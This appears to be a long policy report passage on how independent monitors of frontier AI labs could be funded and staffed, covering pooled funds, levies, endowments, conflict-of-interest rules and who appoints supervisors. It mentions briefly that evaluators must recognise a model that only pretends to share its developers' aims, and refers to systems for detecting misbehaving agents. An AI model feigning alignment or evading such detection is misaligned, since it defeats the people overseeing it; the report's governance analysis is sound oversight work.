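Government licensing might make it safer for monitors to take fees from the companies they check. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed that governments license "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A verifier that could lose its licence would risk more by softening a report than by losing one client. The threat of losing a licence helps only if the licensing agency checks the verifiers' work, for the same reasons that backchecks mattered in the Gujarat experiment.

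With membership dues, all the labs fund the monitor and no lab pays directly for its own inspection. The Frontier Model Forum already collects money from its members, so the labs could probably agree on dues without any new law. Dues also give members a reason to cooperate, since they have paid for the service. But if members' representatives approve the budget, the labs can weaken the monitor without anyone threatening to leave. A lab that has just received a bad report could question whether the inspection team needs to grow next year, and the other labs might agree because it would save them money.

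### Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund

In pooled funding, several companies pay into one fund by a fixed formula, so none pays its own auditor directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed such a fund for the leading AI companies. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A top company with capital spending of $19bn to $100bn would owe roughly $10m to $50m, which the paper compares with the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500 share index. Philanthropists could contribute too.

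The fund would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. They point out that an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, initially ran that fund. Assessors would need a record of testing models and good security, and those working with a single company would rotate after a set period.

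The main advantage is that an assessor who displeased one lab would not lose that lab's fee. The fund would also not have to negotiate its budget every year, because contributions would rise with companies' relevant capital spending. A company that spent $200bn, for example, would owe $100m.

However, capital spending is an awkward base for the charge, because a company that builds its own data centres records them as capital spending, while a lab that rents computing power records most of the cost as an operating expense. Two labs could train equally dangerous models and owe very different amounts. Revenue would be easier to measure, but a charge based on it would collect little from a lab that spends heavily on research and sells little. Total spending on computing, rented or owned, would be a better base if the labs let somebody verify it.

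A harder problem is that the plan relies on voluntary payments. A lab could leave after a critical report, and the remaining labs could agree to cut the rate if they all disliked the assessors. Pooling gives each lab less influence over its own assessor, but the people who run the fund still depend on the labs as a group. If the Frontier Model Forum supplied the first money, its members would also have considerable influence over who ran the fund.

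Koivula and Tlaie accept that funding alone is not enough, and they also call for rules for the profession, adequate access, a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund could write such sanctions into its membership agreement, but a lab willing to leave the fund could probably escape most of them.

### A compulsory levy

American financial auditing has had a compulsory arrangement since 2002. Koivula and Tlaie recall that when the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was found to have been earning millions from it in consulting fees. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the firms that audit listed companies.

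Most of the PCAOB's money comes from the accounting support fee, a yearly charge on listed companies. Each company's share depends on its market value, and brokers and dealers pay a separate portion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves the budget and the fee. An audit firm may not normally sign a clean opinion for a client whose fee is overdue, and losing that opinion would cost a listed company far more than the fee.

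The PCAOB therefore gets most of its funding from thousands of audit clients rather than from the audit firms it inspects. The firms pay some fees, but none of them can reduce the inspectors' budget by withdrawing.

Politicians can reduce the levy, though. The SEC decides every year how much the PCAOB may spend, and Congress can abolish the levy. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC. The provision was dropped only because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in that kind of bill. A levy therefore protects a monitor from an angry company but not from a loss of political support, which companies can lobby to bring about.

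An AI levy would also have a narrower base. If only five or six labs paid, each would have a strong reason to lobby for a lower charge. A legislature could copy the PCAOB more closely by charging a wider group that benefits from trustworthy audits, such as the large businesses that buy frontier models. Each would pay little, and none could threaten the monitor by itself. But they might resent paying for the misbehaviour of a few labs.

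The levy is the strongest of these options against a lab that wants to leave, because the lab can stop paying only by stopping the activity the law charges for. It is also the hardest to get, because a private body cannot compel anyone to pay and SAFA's planners are proceeding without the federal government. To prepare for a levy, they could design a contribution formula that a public authority could later adopt.

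### Trusts and endowments

A company can give up control of money before it knows what the monitor will find. Meta tried this with the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed $130m to an independent trust, expecting the money to cover about six years of costs. Trustees manage the money and pay the Board's costs, and Meta cannot take it back over a ruling it dislikes.

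Meta added $150m to the trust in 2022, only three years after its first commitment. The money kept the Board going but also showed how much it still depended on Meta, because the Board was spending down the trust and one company could refill it. Such a trust protects a monitor best in the years just after a payment. As the balance falls, the monitor's managers have more reason to worry about what the founder thinks of them.

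A permanent endowment would avoid that cycle because the monitor would live on the investment returns. But a monitor that spends $120m a year would need an endowment of about $3bn, assuming its trustees could safely spend 4% of it annually. That is 25 years' budget, and few companies would give that much to a body that had not yet done any work.

One lab may soon have given away much more than such a sum. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, which could make donations to nonprofits, according to *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026). At an illustrative valuation of $1 trillion, those shares would be worth $50bn. Anthropic has not said that it would endow a monitor. The fund will also be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so if it only promised yearly grants, Anthropic would still control the monitor's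 funding.

If a lab did endow a monitor with shares, the trustees should sell them quickly and spread the money across other investments. Otherwise a finding that halved the lab's share price would also halve the endowment, so the monitor would have the same interest in good news as the lab.

Another drawback of an endowment is that the monitor can become slow or careless without losing its funding. The trustees would need a way to replace managers who do poor work, without letting the labs use it to remove managers for doing their jobs well.

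### Where evaluators' money comes from now

METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Beth Barnes runs, relies mainly on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

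METR's funding has grown quickly. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17m from a group of philanthropists, part of a $38m project with the research organisation RAND. METR received $13.6m in contributions in 2024, according to its tax filing, which CNBC cites. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5m in 2026. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71m in commitments in six months.

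That is more than five times its 2024 contributions, though commitments may cover several years and are not the same as yearly income. The increase shows that an evaluator can raise large sums without charging labs. It also supports Koivula and Tlaie's complaint that philanthropy is unpredictable. An organisation cannot easily plan its hiring when its funding prospects change this much within a year, and donors who took up AI safety in 2026 may have moved to other causes by 2029.

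The great advantage of philanthropic funding is that an audited lab cannot cut it. METR has no funding from OpenAI to lose, so it could criticise the company for years without that risk. But donors also have opinions, and an evaluator that depends on donors who are very worried about AI might be uncomfortable reporting that a model is harmless.

Transluce, another nonprofit, has also declined to charge. Its November 2026 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the organisation nor its staff will take payment for a six-week assessment inside OpenAI. The company will cover computing costs and provide devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace.

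The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that studies how to audit frontier labs, launched in January 2026. Its founder, Miles Brundage, formerly led policy research at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that it had raised $7.5m towards a target of $13m. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and the investor Geoff Ralston. AVERI accepts credits from frontier developers for using their models, but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026).

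| Organisation | Main source of money | Cash from labs | Free computing or credits from labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | None | Yes, including from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI |
| Transluce | Not a fee, for its OpenAI pilot | None for the pilot | OpenAI covers the pilot's computing costs |
| AVERI | Donations | None from frontier developers | Accepts credits |
| Apollo Research | Fees for evaluations | Market rates, under its general policy | Its published policy does not address them |
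| Faculty (Accenture) | Fees, for its work at Anthropic | Anthropic pays directly | Works on Anthropic's internal systems |

OpenAI works with different assessors on different terms. METR took no payment for its report on the Hugging Face break-in, but it receives free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Apollo's general policy suggests that it would charge OpenAI for an evaluation, although the policy doesn't describe any particular contract. Readers need to know which arrangement applied, so each report should state the fee, the value of any credits, and anything else the evaluator received from the lab.

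Other evaluators have turned to investors. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how models perform in particular industries, announced a $40m funding round in August 2026, CNBC reports. Investors' money can pay for growth without fees from labs. But investors will eventually want a return, and the obvious customers for AI evaluation include the companies that make the models.

### Free credits, lab shares and access

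An evaluator that takes no money from a lab can still depend on it. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". This disclosure is useful because METR's list of donors alone would not reveal that incentive.

Computing is the easier part to fix. Labs charge for models by the token, a small unit of text, and long tests of agents can use a great many. A well-funded monitor could buy them at the normal price. Alternatively, the shared protocol could require every lab to provide a fixed amount of computing that it could not reduce after a bad report. A monitor should avoid gifts of computing that a lab's manager decides each month whether to renew.

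A monitor cannot buy access to a model that a lab does not sell. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" in their dealings with evaluators. During Transluce's pilot, for instance, its staff may ask for more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A lab could end access the day it read an unwelcome draft, much sooner than a donor could withdraw a grant. Even a monitor with a large endowment would therefore need a right to see what its work requires.

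Donations from lab employees are another indirect tie, and AVERI has accepted some. Brundage describes these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. It is quite plausible that an engineer worried about her employer would give money to a group that wants to audit it. METR used to accept such donations. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* describes a policy that excluded senior decision-makers and kept lab employees' donations below half of METR's funding. METR now rejects any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company.

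The stricter rule makes more sense for METR than for AVERI, because METR publishes findings about particular companies' models. A think tank that writes about auditing in general has fewer chances to favour one lab, although its advice on standards could still help some labs more than others. A monitor has strong reason to adopt METR's present rule, because outsiders cannot tell whether an employee with several million dollars in lab shares is giving out of conscience or trying to buy goodwill.

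Donors who hold shares in a lab but don't work there are harder to keep out. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz also took part. Grants recommended by the fund support METR, as does Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences. AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* lists Coefficient Giving, which distributes much of Moskovitz's money, among AVERI's donors.

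Some of these investors may have since sold or given away their shares, and nothing suggests that they tried to influence a finding. Many longtime funders of AI safety work also thought Anthropic was worth investing in, for much the same reasons. But a monitor with such donors would have trouble convincing OpenAI or Google that it was neutral among the labs. It would be damaged as much by a suspicion that it was too harsh on Anthropic's rivals as by a suspicion that it was too lenient on Anthropic.

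The problem is likely to grow, because Anthropic's new fund, its co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity and its matching of employees' donations would together put roughly 20% of the company's shares towards public purposes. A nonprofit that refused all money that originated in a lab might therefore turn down a large part of future giving on AI. A workable rule would ban gifts from labs, their current staff and the funds they control, and require the monitor to publish the known lab holdings of every other large donor. The rule could also cap the share of the monitor's budget that comes from any one donor.

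### Insurers and customers

Insurers and customers lose money when a model fails, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. Insurers could also act before legislators do. The Decoder reports that Brundage expects companies that depend heavily on AI to ask for an independent evaluation before buying a model, and insurers to ask for one before writing a policy.

If an insurer only demands a certificate, however, the lab will still choose and pay whoever issues it. To change who controls the money, insurers would have to hire the evaluators themselves, perhaps through a joint body funded from premiums.

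Koivula and Tlaie cite a precedent from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. It was the first of the inspection organisations now known as TÜV. The boiler owners paid for the inspections, but an owner who hid a crack risked losing his brewery. By contrast, the harm from an AI lab's mistakes may fall mostly on other people, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want liability laws that make developers responsible for harm, and warn that AI risks may be too widespread for insurers to handle as they do accidents in the car industry.

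Insurers would also have little interest in some of the things a monitor should check. A lab that reports an internal incident two weeks late may break the protocol without causing an insurance claim. Insurers could add to a monitor's income and read its reports critically, but a monitor that relied on their money would probably come to focus on the losses they cover.

### A hypothetical budget for six labs

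Suppose that six labs agree to fund a monitor that spends $120m a year. The figures for this monitor, including the labs' shares, are hypothetical. For comparison, AVERI wanted $13m to pay for 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, $120m a year would support around 260 people, or fewer if the monitor ran expensive tests.

The labs divide the cost by revenue, and their shares are 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4%. The largest lab therefore pays $48m a year. If it leaves, the monitor loses that amount every year, and needs a reserve of $72m to keep going unchanged for 18 months:

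$120m × 40% × 1.5 years = $72m

Equal shares would reduce the damage from that departure, while a commitment to pay for 18 months after giving notice would postpone it.

| | Shares by revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue, with 18 months' binding notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lab's yearly payment | $48m | $20m | $48m |
| Smallest lab's yearly payment | $4.8m | $20m | $4.8m |
| Yearly gap if the largest lab leaves | $48m | $20m | None for 18 months, then $48m |
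| Reserve needed for 18 months | $72m | $30m | None, if the lab keeps paying |
| Rise in the other labs' bills if they fill the gap | 67% | 20% | 67%, after 18 months |

The last row matters because one departure can lead to others. With shares by revenue, the second-largest lab pays $30m. If the largest lab leaves and the others make up the difference, the second-largest lab's bill rises to $50m, and its managers may start to question staying in the scheme. A reserve gives the monitor and the remaining labs time to find another way to cover the shortfall.

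Equal shares look attractive on these figures, but they are hard on small developers. If the six labs had a combined revenue of $120bn, a charge based on revenue would cost each lab 0.1% of its revenue. Equal shares would cost the largest lab about 0.04% and the smallest about 0.42%. An established lab could afford 0.42%, but a new developer with almost no revenue would struggle to find $20m a year. If its rivals insisted on equal shares, that would lend weight to Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel. A compromise is to charge by revenue but cap any one lab's share. A 25% cap would limit the largest lab's payment to $30m and the reserve held in case it left to $45m, although the other five labs would pay $18m more between them.

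The monitor could also cut its spending when a lab left. If it had been spending $30m a year on that lab, the gap would shrink to $18m and the reserve it needed to $27m. But the full $72m is the safer target, because cutting that spending would mean dismissing the staff who knew the lab best, and the monitor would struggle to replace them if the lab came back, by choice or under a government order.

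A reserve sized for one lab's departure would not cover several labs leaving together. If the two largest left, the gap would be $78m a year, and 18 months of cover would cost $117m. If all six left, the same cover would cost $180m. Labs that dislike the same new rule could well leave at the same time, so joint departures deserve more weight here than they would if the monitor had thousands of payers.

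The labs could build the $72m reserve with a 20% surcharge over three years, but the monitor would be vulnerable until they had finished. It would be better for each lab to deposit 18 months of its own share with independent trustees before the monitor starts work. The largest would deposit $72m and the smallest $7.2m, for a total of $180m. A lab that left would forfeit its deposit, so the money would cover any combination of departures. At 4% interest, the deposits would earn $7.2m a year.

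Deposits make a multi-year commitment much easier to enforce. Without them, the monitor would have to sue a lab that stopped paying, and a nonprofit short of money would struggle to fight a long case against one of the richest companies in the world. Even if the monitor won, a bankrupt lab might not be able to pay.

If all six labs commit funding for the same three years, the monitor will spend the third year negotiating its future with every company it inspects. A rolling commitment avoids this by having every lab promise one further year each January, on top of the two it already owes. A lab that declined to renew would still have two years left to pay.

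Finally, a lab can weaken a monitor by keeping its funding flat as the monitor's workload grows. If the budget stays at $120m while the numbers of agents and incidents double, the share that supervisors check will halve. The agreement should therefore let contributions rise with the labs' revenue or spending on computing, and it should not give the labs' representatives a vote to limit the increases.

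## Appointing supervisors and ruling out conflicts of interest

A lab that doesn't control a monitor's funding can still shape the monitor's findings by choosing the people who do the work. It only has to pick honest people who tend to judge leniently, and anyone who later looked for bribes or falsified records would find none.

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who reviews them, and Reuters reports that experts question the evaluators' independence for this reason. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team. For its six-week pilot, Transluce agreed that OpenAI must approve the staff beforehand and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The security check is reasonable, since these people will see unreleased models.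 The conflict check is odder, because OpenAI has much more reason to reject a candidate who is close to Anthropic than one who is close to OpenAI.

A lab that appoints evaluators can also decide how far they advance. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said publicly that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. SecureBio's staff therefore know that the company whose report they are reviewing will make that decision, though it may well do so only on the quality of their work.

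### Who should appoint

The main alternatives differ in what a lab can do about a supervisor it has come to dislike.

| Who appoints | What a displeased lab can do | Nearest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Choose somebody else next time | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| A board of lab representatives | Ask the other labs to help replace the chief supervisor | The Frontier Model Forum has such a board, though it appoints no supervisors |
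| A board with a majority from outside the industry | Try to persuade some of the outside directors | FINRA, whose by-laws require more public governors than industry ones |
| A public authority, by lot or rota from a licensed pool | Object to a particular person and give a reason | Environmental auditors in Gujarat since 2015 |

Rivalry between the labs makes an industry board better at appointing supervisors than it might seem. Google's representative has no obvious reason to protect OpenAI from a strict supervisor. But every lab on the board will be supervised too, so they could all agree to appoint lenient supervisors. They also share an interest in keeping out anyone who thinks frontier models should be built more slowly or not at all.

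Even when outside directors hold a majority on the board, the voting rules matter a good deal. On a board with five outside directors and four from the labs, the labs' directors need to win over only one outsider if a simple majority can dismiss the chief supervisor, and two if dismissal takes six votes. If two outside directors miss a meeting, the labs' directors can outvote the remaining outsiders by four to three, unless the rules require an outside majority among those present.

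An outside majority is also worth little if the labs choose the outsiders. The three companies planning SAFA have reportedly been drawing up the list of its possible leaders. This is hard to avoid for the first board, since somebody has to start the organisation, but the labs could hand later appointments to the outside directors or to universities and public agencies. Congress went further for financial auditing with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which the SEC appoints the five members of the PCAOB. Exactly two of them must be, or have been, certified public accountants, because Congress wanted some members who understood auditing but did not want auditors to hold a majority.

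Labs have the least say over who supervises them when a public authority assigns the supervisors. This also gives the authority power over the labs, and a government that wanted to punish one company could license supervisors hostile to it. Choosing supervisors at random from a pool limits this risk if the authority doesn't control too closely who enters the pool.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is surely that the regulator picks the examiner and the bank has to let that person in.

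A private monitor could copy much of this without waiting for a law. A board with a majority of outside directors could hire the supervisors, and the monitor could assign them to labs in rotation. Labs would no longer have the right to approve supervisors, but a lab could object to a named supervisor within, say, ten days, for example over a security concern. The outside directors would rule on each objection, and the monitor would publish how many each lab had made.

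### Shares, jobs and personal ties

The rules for individuals are at an early stage. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a standard that includes a checklist on the conditions of an evaluation and on conflicts of interest. Its author, the AI Evaluator Forum, is an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce. Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* and finds quite large gaps.

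The checklist's question on employment covers only staff who work for the lab or a direct competitor while evaluating the lab. Someone who left the lab last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Medical and scientific journals have long dealt with this by setting a look-back period. PNAS, for instance, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

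In one recent example from Bak-Coleman, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and was credited on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the recent job. In another, a researcher had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. The same researcher then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Neither example shows that the researcher favoured OpenAI, and the Transluce report was about mental health, not persuasion. But readers would want to know about such ties, and somebody who helped to describe a model's safety for its developer should not be the one to judge whether that description was right.

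Job offers are probably the most troublesome tie, because they can arrive during an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, estimated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bak-Coleman reports, from METR's disclosures, that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, since the checklist's question did not require it. But the disclosure had limited value because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers had to trust the evaluators' judgement.

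A sensible rule would require a supervisor to report any approach from a lab within a day or two and stop work on that lab until the talks end. Waiting until the supervisor accepts an offer would be too late, since the temptation is strongest while the lab is still deciding.

A supervisor might also hope for a later job at a lab they supervise, and the usual remedy is a cooling-off period. For one year after leaving the regulator, senior bank examiners in the United States may not work for a bank they examined. A private monitor would struggle to impose the same rule by contract, because California, where several frontier labs have their headquarters, voids most agreements that stop people from working in their field. An agreement among the labs not to hire former supervisors could violate both that law and antitrust law, so a statute would be the cleanest way to impose a cooling-off period.

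Until there is one, the monitor could keep departing supervisors on its payroll for a notice period, without access to confidential material. The hypothetical monitor with a budget of $120m employed about 260 people. If 40 of them left each year, and each received $300,000 for a year's wait, the monitor would pay $12m, or a tenth of its budget. A six-month wait would halve that. The monitor might reasonably require the full year only of people who had signed findings about a lab.

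Personal ties are harder to write rules for. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that some staff and collaborators on one project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some lab staff. People in a small field in one city will form close relationships, and no rule could ban friendship, but a supervisor should not examine the work of a partner, close relative or housemate. Bak-Coleman points out that an evaluator could get around a rule on personal shareholdings by giving his shares to his sister before he starts work, so the rules should also cover recent gifts of shares to relatives.

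### Ties to a competitor

Most conflict rules deal with the lab under examination, but someone with a stake in Anthropic could also gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. AEF-1 offers weak protection against this. It rules out organisational or financial control by the company whose system is under evaluation, but Bak-Coleman points out that it does not expressly rule out control by a competitor, though it requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter with the panels that write their medical guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

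Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models and is one of the four assessors OpenAI named in November 2026, has ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire turned it down. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, or even that it still holds the shares. Still, an assessor that one lab has invested in and another has considered buying needs rules that most codes for individuals don't contain. An offer to buy the organisation is in effect a job offer to everyone who works there, with a large payment for the founders.

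The rules for a monitor's own staff might look like the following, though a board could reasonably choose somewhat longer or shorter waiting periods.

| Tie to a lab | Supervising that lab | Supervising a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Shares or options | Barred until sold | Barred until sold |
| Past employment | Barred for two years; no review of own work at any time | Allowed, with public disclosure |
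| Past consulting | Barred for two years, or one if the job was small | Allowed, with public disclosure |
| Talks about a job | Step aside from the first contact | Step aside from the first contact |
| Partner, close relative or housemate on the lab's staff | Barred | Allowed, but somebody else signs the findings |

The rules are strictest for shares because their value changes with the findings. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly bars PCAOB members from taking payments from an accounting firm, except for fixed retirement income. That income stays the same whatever the inspectors report, unless the firm goes bankrupt.

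### The rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it looks for evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. They should also have the expertise to recognise how an evaluation can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

The rule on equity is clear and easy to check, but "depend" is more open to interpretation. Accenture helps to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses but is large enough to survive losing that work, so it could pass a test of financial dependence and still have a reason to please its client. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it uses Anthropic's models for free and has six staff working in the company's offices, on the company's hardware. If that counted as operational dependence, embedded work of any kind would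 be impossible, so Anthropic presumably means something narrower, such as being unable to carry on other research without the lab's help.

Anthropic has also had the embedded team work separately within METR, and METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, Clubic reports. This separation mostly protects Anthropic's secrets, but it could also protect independence, because a METR researcher who needs Anthropic's goodwill for another project has less opportunity to soften the team's findings. It would work better if different people managed the two groups.

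OpenAI has added rules on conflicts of interest over the past year. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it offered to pay all its outside assessors and promised that payment would not depend on the results, but it included no rule on conflicts of interest or cooling-off periods. The protocol in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

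Anthropic's criterion covers only current ties, so someone who sold their Anthropic shares and resigned last week would meet it. OpenAI's protocol adds a cooling-off period, which is an improvement in principle, but its effect depends on which employers it covers. Barring an assessor from taking a job at OpenAI protects the findings, whereas barring them from joining Google or Anthropic protects OpenAI's secrets and might even make OpenAI the easiest place for them to work next. A shared protocol should require a cooling-off period before assessors can join any lab they have assessed. If it also restricts moves to competing labs, both periods should be the same length.

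Neither company's rules settle who judges a doubtful case. In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI does, because it approves the staff. A lab's former employees are one such case. According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed criticised the terms of the November assessments. They know where OpenAI keeps its records and whom to ask about what, but they might also bear a grudge. An outside board could weigh their knowledge against that risk. If OpenAI did so, few people would believe it had been fair, whichever way it decided.

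### When the rules exclude most of the experts

Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to balance "required skills and potential bias". This describes the problem honestly, but the policy leaves METR to judge its own staff.

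How much strict conflict-of-interest rules would limit the choice of supervisors depends on how the rules are written. Suppose that 60 people in the world could do the work well, and that 40 of them have worked for a frontier lab in the past two years, eight at each of five labs. Suppose the monitor needs a team of six for each lab, which is also the size of METR's team at Anthropic, or 30 supervisors in total.

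- If the monitor bars everyone who has recently worked for any lab, it has 20 people for 30 posts.
- If it bars people only from supervising their own former employer, every lab can draw on 52 of the 60, and the monitor can fill all 30 posts.

Under the narrower rule, a former Google researcher could supervise Anthropic while still feeling some loyalty to Google. But a monitor that is ten people short would miss far more than one whose staff are slightly partial. A ban on owning shares, however, need not shrink the pool of candidates much, because people can sell their shares if the labs make that possible.

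If even the narrower rule excludes someone indispensable, the monitor could use the cardiologists' approach. The expert could explain how a lab's training system works and suggest where to look, while colleagues without the tie decide what goes in the report and sign it. The report should name the expert and the tie. Some of the work, such as checking when an engineer opened an incident record, does not need an AI researcher. Experienced auditors or security investigators can do it, and many of them have never worked for a lab. If half of the 30 posts went to such people, the monitor could be stricter about the rest.

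### What public law adds

Only a legislature can give a licensing body the power to exclude an unsuitable supervisor from the whole industry. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that legal mandates for outside evaluation would change the balance of power with the labs. Illinois passed such a mandate, SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and requires audits from 2028. A mandate guarantees auditors some business, but it makes them independent only if it also limits the lab's choice of auditor, as years of company-paid audits in Gujarat showed.

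Two California bills proposed state oversight of AI auditors. Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI developers. The attorney general could withdraw a designation if a change compromised the organisation's independence from the AI industry. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed lighter oversight. AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would also receive complaints about them. The register would let a lab's critics look up an auditor's record, but the lab could still choose any auditor on it.

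Europe also lets developers choose their own outside evaluators. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet duties under the EU's AI Act that began to apply that August. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to appointing qualified independent outsiders to evaluate their riskiest models. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds nobody suitable. That exception makes allowance for the shortage of experts, but it also gives a lab a reason not to search hard. If a monitor kept its own list of available supervisors, a lab would find it difficult to claim that it couldn't find one.

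These measures, and the independent verification provision of the federal FRONTIER Act, can be judged mostly by who picks the evaluator for a particular lab, how far back the conflict rules reach, whether those rules cover competitors, and who can revoke a licence. A clause that only requires the evaluator to be "independent" leaves all of this to the company that signs the contract.

### A former researcher applies

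Suppose a researcher left Lab A 14 months ago, after four years there. She built part of its system for detecting misbehaving agents. She still owns shares in Lab A worth $3m, which she cannot freely sell because the company is private. She applies to the monitor to supervise Lab A and says she would also supervise its competitor, Lab B.

She cannot supervise Lab A yet. A finding that cut the company's value by 10% would cost her $300,000, and Anthropic's criterion would exclude her just for holding the shares. But she could truthfully answer no to AEF-1's employment question, since she works for neither lab.

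She should sell her shares in Lab A before she supervises either Lab A or Lab B. A rule that covers only shares in the company being assessed would let her start supervising Lab B immediately. But if a report that delayed Lab B's next model raised the value of Lab A by 3%, she would gain $90,000.

Employees of private companies can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so Lab A could keep her out of the monitor by not arranging one. It might also use her shares to put pressure on her in other ways. In 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had used exit documents to threaten departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The shared protocol should therefore oblige each lab to buy back an appointed supervisor's shares within, say, 60 days, at the price in its most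 recent share sale and without any new conditions. Putting the shares in a blind trust would not help, because she would know that the trust held them.

Once Lab A has paid her, she can join the team at Lab B, with her old job listed in the team's reports. Lab B will probably object that she could carry its secrets back to her former colleagues. The outside directors could answer that objection by requiring her to spend a paid year away from Lab B's confidential material before taking any job at Lab A.

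The two-year bar on her supervising Lab A ends ten months after her application. The monitor could then move her there, and she would be unusually good at the job. She still could not review the detection system she helped build, which is a loss because she would know better than anyone where it was likely to miss a break-in. She can tell the team where to look, but a colleague will have to do the testing and sign the result.

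## Deciding which companies, activities and people are covered

Even good supervisors can do nothing about a lab, test or message that they have no right to examine. A lab that wants less scrutiny can stay out of the protocol, or join and argue that the rules should apply only to the products it sells.

### The companies SAFA would start with

李 reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't expect SAFA's first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody has settled what counts as a "frontier model", which makes it harder to decide who is covered. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, so its standards could apply to Meta later if Meta's models became capable enough. Nobody has explained how SAFA would make a company that had never joined comply.

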